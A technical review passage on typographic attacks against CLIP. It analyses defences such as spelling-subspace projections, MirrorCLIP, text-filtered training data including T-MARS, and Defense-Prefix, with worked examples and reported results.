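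As a made-up example, suppose an embedding had only three numbers: one for looking like an apple, one for looking like an iPod and one for the letters "iPod". The labelled apple is (0.6, 0, 0.8), the caption "Granny Smith" is (1, 0, 0) and the caption "iPod" is (0, 0.6, 0.8). The image's cosine similarity is 0.60 with the apple caption and 0.64 with the iPod caption, so CLIP classifies the image as "iPod". If we drop the third number from all three vectors, the similarities become 1 and 0, and CLIP classifies it as "Granny Smith".

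Real embeddings have no number set aside for letters, so the researchers had to learn which directions to keep. Each of their training examples had five parts.

| Symbol | Part |
|---|---|
| $x_i$ | a photograph from ImageNet |
| $y_i$ | its typed class name, as in "an image of a spaniel" |
| $x_t$ | a picture of a string of letters on a white background |
| $y_t$ | the same string, typed |
| $x_{it}$ | the photograph with the string written on it |

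Half of the strings were English words and half were random letters. The researchers kept a tenth of their roughly 200,000 English words for testing.

They then defined six losses. Each is CLIP's contrastive loss for one pairing of these parts, computed after the projection. Three of them ($L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_6$) are low when the projection preserves the object. They pair the labelled photograph with the plain one ($L_1$), and each of the two photographs with the class name. The other three ($L_3$, $L_4$ and $L_5$) are low when it preserves the spelling. They pair the typed string with its picture, and the labelled photograph with each of these. Reversing the signs gives two opposite goals:

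$$L_{\text{spell}}=-L_1-L_2-L_6+L_3+L_4+L_5+\gamma R(W)$$

$$L_{\text{forget}}=L_1+L_2+L_6-L_3-L_4-L_5+\gamma R(W)$$

Training minimizes the total, so a minus sign pushes the projection to do badly at that task. The "learn to spell" projection should match strings and ignore objects, and the "forget to spell" projection should do the reverse.

The last term is a penalty with weight $\gamma=0.5$:

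$$R(W)=\lVert I-WW^{\top}\rVert$$

It is zero when the rows of $W$ all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. $W$ then picks out a $k$-dimensional part of the embedding space without stretching it. If $k$ is 512, $W$ can only rotate the space, which leaves every CLIP score unchanged, so any benefit must come from discarding directions.

Each final version used four of the six losses, because using all six gave slightly worse results. "Learn to spell" used $-L_1+L_3+L_4+L_5$, and "forget to spell" used $L_1+L_2+L_6-L_5$.

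### Results of the two projections

The researchers tried sizes from 32 to 512 in steps of 32 for "learn to spell", and 64 worked best. They chose 256 for "forget to spell". In the matching tasks below, the model had to pick the right item out of 20,258.

| Task | CLIP | Learn to spell | Forget to spell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the object in a plain photograph | 56.7% | 0.2% | 50.4% |
| Naming the object in a labelled photograph | 33.0% | 0.1% | 40.6% |
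| Matching a drawn English word to the typed word | 76.3% | 91.9% | 1.4% |
| Matching a drawn nonsense string to the typed string | 61.9% | 88.2% | 0.1% |
| Matching a photograph labelled with an English word to the typed word | 62.6% | 90.3% | 0.2% |

"Learn to spell" has an eighth of CLIP's dimensions but reads drawn strings much better than CLIP. Its accuracy at naming objects is close to chance. The discarded directions seem to have added mostly noise to the spelling task.

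But the projection had been trained on strings drawn in the same way. On IIIT5K, the collection of words cropped from photographs, 64 dimensions gave 64.6% with a list of 1,000 words, 128 dimensions gave 67.7%, and the full embedding gave 69.4%. So a small part of the embedding holds most of what CLIP needs to read photographed words, but the large improvement on drawn strings doesn't carry over to photographs.

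The other 448 dimensions may still contain spelling information. The projection needs only one set of directions that works for reading, and the rest of the embedding could hold a second copy. One could check this by removing the 64 dimensions and testing whether CLIP still reads. Materzyńska and colleagues instead trained a separate "forget to spell" projection. They describe the two subspaces as orthogonal, but the penalty only makes the rows within each matrix perpendicular to each other, so the two subspaces may overlap.

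Without the penalty, accuracy on plain photographs fell to 12.9%. This is probably because an unrestricted matrix can distort the similarities CLIP learned from 400 million pairs, and one pass through ImageNet is not enough to rebuild them.

"Forget to spell" removed nearly all of the direct link between printed and typed words, though slightly less of it for English words than for nonsense. The difference is similar when both sides are images. The projection still matched a labelled photograph to the picture of the right English word 9.1% of the time, compared with 2.0% for nonsense strings. CLIP itself scored 98.9% and 95.6%. The remaining link for English words may come from the weak connection between a printed word and the thing it names, which nonsense strings lack. A projection that preserves what a picture shows would have trouble removing that connection. This is only a guess, since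 English words may also be easier to tell apart for other reasons.

### What the lost accuracy implies

Adding a string of text to the photographs lowers CLIP's accuracy by 23.7 percentage points without the projection and by 9.8 points with it. The projection raised accuracy on photographs with text by 7.6 points but lowered accuracy on plain ones by 6.4, so nearly half of the reduction in the gap comes from doing worse on plain photographs.

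The loss may occur because CLIP uses some of the same directions for words and for objects. Reducing 512 dimensions to 256 may also discard useful information, whatever the projection is trained to do. In addition, some ImageNet photographs contain helpful writing, such as a brand name on a product, which a model that can't read is unable to use. Training a projection of the same size on the same photographs, without using text strings, would help distinguish these explanations.

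Results on other datasets suggest that the training data is also part of the problem. *CLIP in Mirror* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) reports the projection's accuracy on ten standard datasets. Accuracy fell by 7.7 points on ImageNet, which supplied the training photographs, and by an average of 12.6 points on the other nine. On photographs of food, it fell from 84.1% to 55.0%. On food, cars and aircraft, the projection did worse than plain CLIP even when the pictures had misleading words on them.

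The projection seems to have kept the directions that separate ImageNet's classes and discarded some that separate one dish or car from another. The drop in clean accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much CLIP's representations of words and objects overlap.

On the Disentangling photographs, "forget to spell" raised accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2%, or about 50 more correct answers on 180 pictures, even though the projection was trained only on text added by software. The gains were much smaller on the other sets of real photographs in Wang and colleagues' comparison, at 5.5 points on the PAINT set and 10.9 on RTA-100. The Disentangling set seems to be an unusually favorable test because it has only eight misleading words.

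### Generating images with the projections

Materzyńska and colleagues also used the projections to guide VQGAN, an image generator. It starts from a random picture, which an optimizer repeatedly changes to raise its CLIP score with a typed prompt. When ordinary CLIP guides the process, the generator often draws the prompt's letters. For "peas", it produced both the vegetable and the word.

This is a demanding test because the optimizer will use anything that raises the score. If letters still raise the score after a projection, they should appear in the pictures.

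The researchers used ordinary CLIP and each projection to generate 1,000 images from English words and 1,000 from nonsense strings. They then ran a text-recognition program on the images. They counted a detection if the word covered more than a tenth of the image and shared at least two letters with the prompt.

"Learn to spell" produced text in 25.4 percentage points more of the images than ordinary CLIP, and in 54.9 points more than "forget to spell". The paper gives a rate close to zero for "forget to spell", which would make the rate about 55% for "learn to spell" and 30% for ordinary CLIP. The differences were larger for English words than for nonsense strings, which have no visual meaning and so leave the generator little to draw except letters.

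The near-zero rate somewhat overstates the success. Images made with "forget to spell" still contained textures that looked like writing, though more like Asian scripts than the Latin alphabet. The detection rule ignores these textures because it requires letters from the prompt. The projection apparently stopped rewarding particular spellings but did not entirely remove the general look of text.

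### Comparing an image with its mirror image

Mirroring a picture makes words in it hard to read, but a dog still looks like a dog. Wang and colleagues used this difference to build a method called MirrorCLIP. It requires no training, but it runs the image encoder twice for each picture.

In a first check over ten datasets, the cosine similarity between an image's embedding and its mirror image's averaged 0.985. As expected, adding a word to each image lowered the average, to 0.823.

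A similarity of 0.985 doesn't guarantee that the two embeddings represent the same content. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) collected pairs of visibly different images whose CLIP embeddings had a similarity above 0.95. But mirroring the pictures also barely affected recognition, lowering CLIP's average accuracy on the ten datasets from 61.6% to 61.4%.

Let $X$ be the embedding of the original image and $X^f$ the embedding of the mirrored one. MirrorCLIP goes through the 512 positions and checks whether the number in each has the same sign in both. The text mask $M^t$ is 1 where the signs differ and 0 elsewhere, and the visual mask $M^v$ is the opposite. Adding a word to the images raised the average share of positions in the text mask from 6.8% to 24.3%. With $\odot$ for multiplication position by position, the text features and visual features are

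$$X^t=X\odot M^t+(X-X^f)\odot M^v$$

$$X^v=X^f+X\odot M^v$$

Here is an invented example with four positions.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, $X$ | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Mirrored, $X^f$ | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Text mask, $M^t$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Text features, $X^t$ | 0 | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Visual features, $X^v$ | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.5 |

The method is close to adding and subtracting the two embeddings. The signs agree at most positions, and there the visual features are the sum and the text features are the difference.

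It is unclear whether the masks are a good idea. CLIP scores stay the same if we rotate all the embeddings together, so the loss gives no special meaning to individual positions, but the rotation would change which signs differ. Wang and colleagues compare their filters with cruder ones that set the unwanted positions to zero, but not with the plain sum and difference.

### What mirroring achieves

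The table gives Wang and colleagues' results for OpenAI's ViT-B/32. The word test asks which word is written in the picture.

| | CLIP | Mirrored image alone | Visual features | Text features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, no added text | 61.6% | 61.4% | 62.0% | 3.5% |
| Objects, words added by software | 34.6% | 51.7% | 50.1% | 0.7% |
| Objects, real labels | 47.4% | 70.3% | 68.7% | 1.2% |
| Words on real labels | 36.4% | 0.6% | 5.3% | 72.5% |

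Compared with ordinary CLIP, the visual features improved object recognition by 21.3 points on images with real labels and 15.5 points on images with words added by software. The paper highlights gains of 4.17 and 5.89 points, which are relative to Defense-Prefix, an earlier defence. Across three real and three software-made test sets, the text features raised word recognition from 39.3% to 73.95%. The method also worked with one of OpenAI's ResNets, raising word recognition from 57.9% to 92.7%.

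(The paper seems to have swapped MirrorCLIP's results for two sets of real photographs. It gives 67.27% for the Disentangling set and 73.89% for the PAINT set, but 67.27% is 74 out of PAINT's 110 photographs and 73.89% is 133 out of Disentangling's 180. The average is the same either way.)

In the second column, mirroring the picture and using CLIP as normal works slightly better on misleading words than the full MirrorCLIP method, which weakens the case for using MirrorCLIP as a defence. Wang and colleagues keep the original embedding in the formula to handle pictures whose text is already mirrored, since mirroring these again makes the word readable. When they tested such pictures, the mirrored image alone scored 37.6% and the visual features scored 50.3%.

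The visual features are robust mostly because they use a second, mirrored picture in which the word is hard to read, so they don't show that words and objects occupy separate directions in the embedding of the original picture. The text features are better evidence for separate directions. Subtracting the mirrored picture's embedding from the original leaves a vector that matches the typed word far better than the original embedding did, so the word's contribution must be at least roughly separate from the object's.

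Mirroring doesn't fully restore accuracy, either. On pictures with software-added text, accuracy after mirroring was still about 10 points lower than without the text. The letters may hide part of the object, or CLIP may still respond to them as clutter. Large nonsense words also changed many of CLIP's answers in Lemesle and colleagues' experiment, so the clutter explanation seems plausible.

The text features may contain more information about objects than the low figures in the table's last column suggest. Those figures are zero-shot accuracies, which only measure what can be detected by comparing the features with captions, and a linear probe might find more.

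### Symmetric words, and left and right

MirrorCLIP should fail on words that look the same in a mirror. Wang and colleagues wrote five such words ("wow", "noon", "mom", "nun" and "minim") on images from three datasets, and did the same with 26 ordinary palindromes such as "did", which looks something like "bib" when mirrored. MirrorCLIP improved accuracy by 13.9 points for the ordinary palindromes and by 5.3 points for the symmetric words. On food pictures with symmetric words, it was 3.8 points less accurate than plain CLIP.

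None of the five symmetric words names a class in these datasets, so the test mostly measures how well the method handles a distracting word. A symmetric word that names one of the possible answers would be a harder test. Wang and colleagues say that symmetric words are rare, which is true of horizontal text. But "TOMATO" written in capitals and stacked vertically also looks the same in a mirror, because each letter is symmetric. An attacker who knew about the defence could also write a word twice, once normally and once mirrored.

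Mirroring changes more than text. In *Visual Chirality*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell mirrored Instagram photographs from the originals. Even after they removed pictures with text from the training set, the network was right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its clues included wristwatches, which side of a shirt the buttons are on, and how people hold guitars. MirrorCLIP would count any effect of these clues on the embedding as text.

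CLIP's embeddings do contain information of this kind. In *Discarded or Unreachable?*, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) tested ten CLIP-type image encoders on photographs of two objects side by side. They subtracted the embedding of each mirrored photograph from that of the original, much as MirrorCLIP does, and trained a linear probe on the difference to predict which object was on the left. The probe's accuracy ranged from 77% to 99%, depending on the encoder. They note that MirrorCLIP discards this difference as an effect of rendered text. MirrorCLIP's "text features" would be better described as everything that mirroring changes.

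The same experiments help explain why this does so little harm in zero-shot classification. When Mostajabdaveh and Zhou gave the encoders a caption about left and right and made them choose between a photograph and its mirror image, all ten did no better than chance. The embeddings contained the left-right information, but matching them with ordinary captions couldn't recover it. Discarding that information does little harm if the captions only name objects, as they do in Wang and colleagues' ten datasets. It could harm a classifier trained on the embeddings to tell a "turn left" sign from a "turn right" sign, because adding an image's embedding to its mirror image's gives nearly the same result for both signs.

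## Removing or masking text in the training data

The projections and MirrorCLIP start from a CLIP model that can already read. The alternative is to remove or mask text in the training data and train a new model, so that it is less likely to learn to read. This takes far more compute, but it doesn't require finding out where CLIP stores information about words.

Two image-caption pairs from LAION-2B illustrate how the filters differ. One is a jar captioned "Everton Mints 150g Jar", and the other is a book cover whose caption begins "Year of Yes: How to Dance It Out". Suppose that the jar's label gives the brand name and that the cover shows little besides its title and author. Then both captions repeat writing in the image. If we paint out the writing, the jar still looks like a jar of mints, so a model that can't read could learn something from that pair. It could learn almost nothing from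 the book cover, because nothing left on it identifies the book.

### Dropping every image with text

The simplest filter discards both pairs, because both images contain text. Lin and colleagues used it to build a text-free training set from LAION-2B. They removed every image in which DeepSolo found text, then kept pairs with a CLIP score above 0.3 and an aesthetics score above 0.45. After removing duplicates, they had 107 million pairs and trained a CLIP model on them from scratch.

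| Model | Training pairs | Drawn-word score | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-free LAION | 107 million | 0.163 | 52.6% |
| DataComp, unfiltered | 128 million | 0.268 | 17.6% |
| DataComp, unfiltered | 1.28 billion | 0.338 | 45.9% |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 400 million | 0.317 | 63.3% |
| OpenCLIP | 2 billion | 0.368 | 66.6% |

The text-free model is 10.7 percentage points less accurate on ImageNet than OpenAI's CLIP, but OpenAI had almost four times as many pairs, so the gap can't be attributed to removing text alone. The text-free model also did better than a DataComp model with twelve times as many pairs, but the other filters probably improved its data too, so this doesn't show that removing text helps. Lin and colleagues didn't train the second model needed to measure the effect of removing text, which would use 107 million pairs chosen in the same way but without regard to text.

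The drop in the drawn-word score is more informative. The smaller DataComp model scored 0.268 with about as much data and much worse object recognition, so a small training set probably can't explain the 0.163. But the DataComp model saw only 128 million samples, probably too few to learn to read, so its score may not reflect much reading ability. Lin and colleagues point out that text detection is imperfect, so their set still contains some parrot captions.

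Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) included the missing control in *Less is More*, on a larger scale. They had 1.1 billion pairs, mostly from an internal Apple collection. A text detector found writing in about 40% of the images. Dropping these left 0.7 billion pairs, and as a control they drew 0.7 billion pairs at random from the full set. They trained a ViT-B/16 on each of the three sets for the same number of steps. Each model saw about 11 billion samples, or roughly ten passes through the full set and sixteen through each of the smaller ones.

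The models were tested on ImageNet-Atr, a copy of ImageNet's 50,000 evaluation images with the name of a wrong class written at a random place on each. The wrong class was the one that OpenAI's CLIP most often confused with the correct class in a sample of 1% of the images. If the sample showed no confusions for a class, the class whose name had the most similar text embedding was used instead. The sample had only 500 images for 1,000 classes, so most of the wrong classes must have been chosen by name similarity.

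| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNet-Atr |
|---|---|---|
| All 1.1 billion pairs | 68.7% | 35.7% |
| 0.7 billion random pairs | 68.2% | 35.7% |
| 0.7 billion pairs without text | 70.8% | 68.8% |
| All 1.1 billion pairs, text blurred | 68.3% | 45.8% |

The misleading words lowered the text-free model's score by 2 points, compared with more than 32 for the model trained on random pairs. Since the two models had the same design, number of pairs and number of steps, the difference must come from which pairs they were trained on. This is strong evidence that CLIP is easy to mislead because its training data includes images with text. The comparison doesn't show whether parrot captions or labels next to the things they name are responsible, because dropping the images removes both.

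The text-free model was also 2.6 points more accurate on plain photographs than the model trained on random pairs. With the larger ViT-L/14, this advantage fell to 1.2 points (76.3% versus 75.1%), and the model trained on all 1.1 billion pairs was only 0.3 points behind the text-free one. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that dropping so much data may become less attractive as models grow. But the protection against misleading words didn't shrink. The text-free ViT-L/14 scored 74.6% on ImageNet-Atr, and the one trained on random pairs scored 40.9%.

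ImageNet-Atr contains only words added by software, so these results don't show how the models handle a handwritten note. SCAM found that software-added words mislead models more often than handwriting does, which suggests that the text-free models would do well on real labels too.

Removing or masking text in the training data may leave the model unable to read. Cao and colleagues accept this and recommend a separate text-recognition program for things like book titles, but they don't measure how much reading ability is lost. Lin and colleagues give some idea of the loss with their BLIP models, which they trained on 3 million pairs and then fine-tuned for each task, including finding the right picture for a caption. On COCO, a set of ordinary photographs, training on pictures without text raised accuracy in this task slightly, from 48.9% to 50.0%. On TextCaps, whose captions mention the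 writing in the pictures, it lowered accuracy from 56.3% to 31.8%.

### Blurring the text

Blurring keeps both the jar and the book but makes their writing unreadable. Cao and colleagues shrank each image to 224 by 224 pixels and blurred the areas where the detector found text. This raised accuracy on ImageNet-Atr by only 10 points (last row of the table), compared with 33 for dropping the images.

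It's surprising that blurring worked so much less well. Cao and colleagues also compared the models' training loss on ordinary batches with their loss on batches without text. The models trained on unaltered images had a lower loss on ordinary batches, as expected if text makes it easier to match a picture with its caption. The text-free and blurred models had a higher loss on ordinary batches. So the blurred model seems to have become much worse at using text to match captions, but it was still easy to mislead.

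One possible explanation is that the detector misses some words. Suppose it finds the large title on the book but not the author's name in small print. Dropping the image also removes the name, but blurring the title leaves the name readable, and the caption still repeats it. Very large letters might also remain partly legible after blurring. Cao and colleagues didn't test either explanation. Running a second, more sensitive detector on the blurred images could test the first.

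Blurring also leaves the captions unchanged. The book's caption still gives a title that no longer appears in the picture, so the pair is close to useless. This may be why the blurred set did no better than the original on plain photographs.

### Dropping images whose text matches the caption

A narrower filter keeps images with text unless the caption repeats it. *Filtering, Distillation, and Hard Negatives for Vision-Language Pre-Training* (Radenovic, Dubey and colleagues, 2023) uses this as one of three filters for LAION-2B. The filter removes an image-caption pair if a text-spotting program reads text with at least 80% confidence and at least five characters in a row match the caption.

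This filter discards both the jar and the book because "Everton" and "Dance" are long enough to match. It would keep the same photograph of the jar if the caption were "sweets on a kitchen shelf". Printed text that consists only of "iPod" is too short to trigger the rule, at four letters, so a model could still learn some short words from their captions. The researchers found by inspection that most failures involved non-English text.

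Their other two filters require the caption to describe at least one relation or attribute of an object and to contain an action. The action requirement is partly meant to remove product photographs. The jar's caption contains no action, so the full procedure would discard that example anyway. The researchers added the filters one at a time and trained a ViT-B/32 on 4 billion samples after each addition, so we can see what the text filter contributes.

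| Training data | Pairs | ImageNet | COCO, finding the image for a caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 1.98 billion | 60.8% | 33.7% |
| Both caption filters | 642 million | 58.7% | 35.9% |
| Both caption filters and the text filter | 438 million | 61.5% | 37.6% |
| CLIP score of at least 0.35 | 440 million | 52.5% | 29.8% |

The text filter removed 32% of the remaining pairs and raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.8 points. There is no random set of 438 million pairs for comparison. But discarding pairs at random would hardly have improved the model, so the gain must come from which pairs the filter removed.

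The filter in the last row kept the pairs with the highest CLIP scores. It left almost the same number of pairs, but the model was 9 points worse on ImageNet. Radenovic and colleagues say that this filter was too strict and removed useful pairs. The model may also have done worse because many of the highest scores go to captions that repeat the text in the image, as Lin and colleagues' results suggest.

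Radenovic and colleagues wanted to improve object recognition and the matching of images with captions. They didn't test whether their models could read or whether a misleading label would fool them, so we can only guess that removing most of the repetition makes CLIP harder to mislead.

### Dropping pairs that only the text connects

The text-matching filter discards the jar although its picture fits the caption. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, tried to keep such pairs and discard only those like the book. T-MARS stands for Text Masking and Re-Scoring, and it has three steps:

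1. A text detector marks the areas of the image that contain writing. It doesn't need to recognize the words, which makes this step about ten times cheaper than text matching.
2. The program fills each area with the average color of the pixels around it.
3. An existing CLIP model computes the score of the masked image with the original caption. T-MARS keeps the half of the pairs with the highest scores.

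If $x$ is the image, $c$ the caption and $m(x)$ the masked image, T-MARS keeps the pair when

$$s\big(f(m(x)),\,g(c)\big)\geq\alpha$$

where $f$ and $g$ are CLIP's image and text encoders, $s$ is the cosine similarity and $\alpha$ is the median score. In their DataComp experiments, Maini and colleagues used a fixed threshold of 0.281 instead.

Suppose the jar and the book both score 0.34 before masking, and the jar scores 0.30 and the book 0.18 afterward (these scores are made up). With a threshold of 0.281, T-MARS keeps the jar and discards the book. LAION's filter would have kept both, because it scored the original images. T-MARS uses the masked image only for scoring, so the new model trains on the original photograph of the jar, including its label.

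Before designing the filter, Maini and colleagues sorted 500 random image-caption pairs from LAION by hand. The table shows what they found and the share of each group that two filters kept.

| What fits the caption | Pairs | Kept by text matching | Kept by T-MARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The picture, which has no text | 234 | 99% | 67% |
| The picture, but not its text | 49 | 89% | 71% |
| Both the picture and its text (the jar) | 96 | 22% | 48% |
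| Only the text (the book) | 103 | 8% | 7% |
| Neither | 18 | 100% | 29% |

Both filters remove nearly all the pairs like the book. T-MARS keeps about twice as many pairs like the jar as the other filter does, but it still removes half of them. It also removes a third of the pictures without text, because their captions score poorly, and most of the captions that have nothing to do with their images. T-MARS is therefore partly a general quality filter, and some of its benefit may not come from how it treats text.

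Using 64 million pairs from LAION-400M, Maini and colleagues trained ResNet-50 models on the full pool, on the half with the highest ordinary CLIP scores, and on the half with the highest CLIP scores after text in the images was masked. Every model saw 64 million samples during training. ImageNet accuracy was 26.3% for the full pool, 25.7% for ordinary scores, 32.5% for masked scores, and 29.1% for text matching. The two halves chosen by CLIP score are the same size and were selected in the same way except for the masking, so the masking accounts for the gain of 6.8 percentage points between them.

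The comparison may be unfair to text matching, though. Text matching removed about 35% of the pairs in the sample of 500, but only 13.6% in the LAION training experiments. An appendix wrongly describes these proportions as about the same. If the version used in the training experiments missed much of the matching text, a better one might come closer to T-MARS.

### How the gains of T-MARS change with scale

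In the DataComp benchmark, researchers filter the same pool of image-text pairs from the web and train with the same settings, so differences in accuracy come from which pairs they keep. Maini and colleagues entered T-MARS at the benchmark's two smaller sizes.

| ImageNet accuracy | Small pool (12.8 million) | Medium pool (128 million) |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 2.5% | 17.6% |
| CLIP score | 5.1% | 27.3% |
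| Text matching | 5.7% | 29.4% |
| T-MARS | 6.4% | 33.0% |
| T-MARS and C-SSFT | 6.5% | 33.8% |

C-SSFT, another filter by the same team, fine-tunes a CLIP model on a cleaner dataset and removes the pairs that score lowest during fine-tuning, which are often mismatched. The paper's headline gain of 6.5 points over CLIP-score filtering comes from using T-MARS and C-SSFT together. T-MARS alone gained 5.7 points on the medium pool and 1.3 on the small one.

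The advantage over unfiltered LAION data also grew with the size of the pool. For ResNet-50, it was 0.9 points with 2 million pairs, 2.5 with 8 million and 6.1 with 64 million. It seems doubtful that the advantage will keep growing by about the same amount each time the data doubles, as Maini and colleagues expect. Their largest models saw 128 million samples, while Cao and colleagues' saw 11 billion and gained only 1 to 3 points on plain photographs from dropping images with text. The comparison is loose because the filters and data differ, but it suggests that the benefit for object recognition eventually levels off or shrinks. In a short training run, book covers may take the place of images that would teach the model more about objects, whereas a model that trains for longer can learn from both.

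### Does T-MARS stop CLIP reading?

Maini and colleagues wanted better visual features and didn't test reading or typographic attacks. In their sample of 500, the text fits the caption in 40% of the pairs before filtering. From this sample, we estimate that the share falls to about 22% among the pairs T-MARS keeps and about 9% among those text matching keeps. Text matching is therefore the better choice for someone who wants CLIP to ignore text, even though T-MARS gives better object recognition.

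One small controlled experiment hints that T-MARS might reduce reading more than the 22% suggests. Maini and colleagues wrote captions on pictures and added them to a training set of 180,000 ordinary pairs. When all the added pictures fitted their captions, the model easily ignored the writing. Using the writing became worthwhile only after they added pairs in which only the text matched the caption. If this were true of web data as well, models would learn to read mostly from the book covers, nearly all of which T-MARS removes. But the models in the experiment saw only about 600,000 samples, far fewer than CLIP seems to need before it can read. A model that trains for longer might well learn to read from the jars too.

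The experiment mainly measured how useful each kind of image-caption pair is for learning to recognize objects. Pictures that fitted their captions helped about equally whether they contained matching text, unrelated text or no text. This supports keeping such pictures even when they contain text. Pairs connected only by text did slightly more harm than mislabelled ones. However, the researchers made these pairs by writing a caption on an unrelated picture, so they were mislabelled pairs with text added. Real pairs connected only by text, such as a book cover and its title, needn't show the wrong object and are probably less harmful.

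### Rewriting the captions

All the filters that drop images also lose whatever else those images show. Rewriting the captions instead would keep both of our examples. The jar's new caption might be "a glass jar of striped sweets", and the book's "a book with a plain cover". The writing would still be in the pictures, but reading it would no longer help the model pick the right caption.

Maini and colleagues compare T-MARS with a method of this kind, in which Nguyen and colleagues replaced noisy web captions with captions generated by BLIP. On DataComp's medium pool, the two methods did about equally well on average, but T-MARS was more than 2 points better on ImageNet. The comparison does not show whether the new captions made the model worse at reading text in images.

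The result would depend on whether the captioning model can transcribe text in images. If it writes "a jar of Everton Mints", the new caption repeats the label, as the old one did. This ability can vary widely with the training data. On TextCaps, Lin and colleagues' BLIP model trained only on images with text scored 92.1 for similarity to human captions, while the one trained on images without text scored 41.5. The second kind of model would be the better choice for avoiding repeated labels. It also described COCO's ordinary photographs better, scoring 116.2 compared with 108.9 on the same measure.

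## Learned prefixes and patched weights

Training a large CLIP-type model from scratch can take hundreds of thousands of GPU hours, according to *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*. Two methods use less compute by starting from a trained model and adding a round of training on pictures with misleading words. Defense-Prefix learns one extra word for the prompt and leaves both encoders unchanged. PAINT trains the image encoder further and then averages its new weights with the old ones.

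### A learned word before the class name

In ordinary zero-shot classification, the prompt for a class might be "a photo of a mouse". Azuma and Matsui put an invented word before the class name, giving "a photo of a DP mouse". CLIP's text encoder first turns each word of a prompt into a vector, and training changes only the vector for "DP". The same vector then goes before every class name.

In the earlier example, the three numbers in each embedding stood for the apple, the iPod and the letters "iPod". CLIP matched the labelled apple, (0.6, 0, 0.8), with the caption "iPod", (0, 0.6, 0.8). An ideal prefix would change the caption's embedding to (0, 1, 0), which represents the device but not the spelling. The image's similarity to that caption would then fall to 0, and CLIP would choose "Granny Smith". Unlike the "forget to spell" projection, the prefix does not change the image's embedding.

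To learn the vector, Azuma and Matsui used pairs of pictures from ImageNet-100, one plain and one with the name of a wrong class written on it by software. Let $u$ be the embedding of the plain picture, $\bar u$ the embedding of the attacked one, and $y$ the right class. Write $p_k(u)$ for the probability that CLIP gives class $k$ with ordinary prompts, and $q_k(u)$ for the probability with the prefix. The defense loss is the usual classification loss on the attacked picture:

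$$L_{\text{defense}}=-\log q_y(\bar u)$$

For example, if the labelled apple scores 0.26 with the apple prompt and 0.30 with the iPod prompt, the correct apple prompt gets a probability of 1.8% and the loss is 4.0. If the prefix lowers the iPod score to 0.24 and doesn't change the apple score, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13.

A prefix trained only on this loss could distort what the class names mean. The identity loss therefore compares the probabilities with and without the prefix on the plain picture, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

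$$L_{\text{identity}}=\sum_k p_k(u)\,\log\frac{p_k(u)}{q_k(u)}$$

It is zero when the prefix changes nothing, so it also rewards the prefix for preserving CLIP's mistakes on plain pictures. Training minimizes $L_{\text{defense}}+3L_{\text{identity}}$.

### How well the prefix works

Azuma and Matsui tested the prefix with OpenAI's ViT-B/32.

| Test pictures | CLIP | With the prefix |
|---|---|---|
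| Ten standard datasets, plain | 61.6% | 60.9% |
| The same datasets, words added by software | 34.6% | 44.2% |
| Disentangling photographs | 43.3% | 71.9% |
| PAINT photographs | 50.0% | 63.6% |
| RTA-100 | 47.2% | 58.0% |

On the software-made attacks, the prefix recovered a little over a third of the accuracy lost to the words. On real labels, the paper reports an average gain of 17.7 points, but this average weights the three sets equally, and most of the gain comes from the small Disentangling set. Weighting every photograph equally gives a gain of about 13 points.

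The small loss on plain pictures is probably not meaningful. When Azuma and Matsui changed the weight of the identity loss from 3 to 2.5, average accuracy was 61.8%, slightly above ordinary CLIP's. However, accuracy fell on some datasets, from 44.6% to 40.6% on textures and from 66.3% to 63.8% on flowers.

Without the identity loss, accuracy on plain pictures dropped to 55.4%, so the loss does help preserve that accuracy. Training with only the identity loss raised accuracy on real labels from 46.8% to 51.2%, about a quarter of the full gain, even though nothing in the training discouraged CLIP from choosing the written word. Perhaps any unfamiliar word in the prompt slightly weakens the prompt's match with the printed name. The gain could also be chance, since two of the three sets are small and accuracy on the software-made attacks hardly changed.

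The prefix worked almost as well at the start of the prompt as before the class name, but much less well at the end, where accuracy on real labels was 55.7%. CLIP's text encoder reads a prompt from left to right, so a word at the end can't affect how the encoder processes the class name. Using more invented words worked less well. With three, accuracy on plain pictures fell to 47.3%, which suggests that the words are hard to train together.

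Azuma and Matsui also tried the method on RegionCLIP, an object detector whose image encoder started as CLIP's and was then trained further. They trained a prefix for the CLIP model that RegionCLIP is based on (RN50x4) and used it in the detector without any more training. To attack the detector, they digitally added a misleading word inside the box around every object. The table shows AP50 results on COCO. AP50 is a score out of 100 in which a detection counts as correct if the name is right and the box overlaps the true one by at least half.

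| | Plain pictures | Attacked | Attacked, with the prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector receives the true boxes | 65.5 | 25.0 | 41.0 |
| Detector finds its own boxes | 29.6 | 11.0 | 14.4 |

The 16-point gain the paper highlights was measured with true boxes, which a detector wouldn't have in practice. With the detector's own boxes, the gain was 3.4 points. The prefix barely affected results on plain pictures in either case. It is still notable that the prefix worked at all with an image encoder that had changed since CLIP's training.

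### What a prefix cannot protect

Because the image embeddings stay the same, someone who has already stored embeddings for millions of pictures can add the prefix without recomputing them. It should also be possible to choose whether to use the prefix for each typed search query, so that someone could use it to find pictures of mice and leave it out to find a sign that says "mouse". Azuma and Matsui didn't test search, but this follows from how the method works.

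The prefix has no effect when there is no text prompt. In image-to-image search, the user supplies a picture and the system returns the pictures with the most similar embeddings. In the three-number example, the labelled apple has a similarity of 0.6 with a plain apple, (1, 0, 0), and 0.8 with a picture of the word "iPod", (0, 0, 1), so the picture of the word ranks first. The prefix also has no effect on grouping pictures by similarity or on a linear probe trained on the embeddings.

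The learned vector also can't help vision-language models like LLaVA, because they don't use CLIP's text encoder or compare the picture with class names. The user's question goes to the language model, for which the vector has no meaning. One could train a similar vector for the language model, but that would be a new defence, and the image encoder would still send the language model the same information about the written word.

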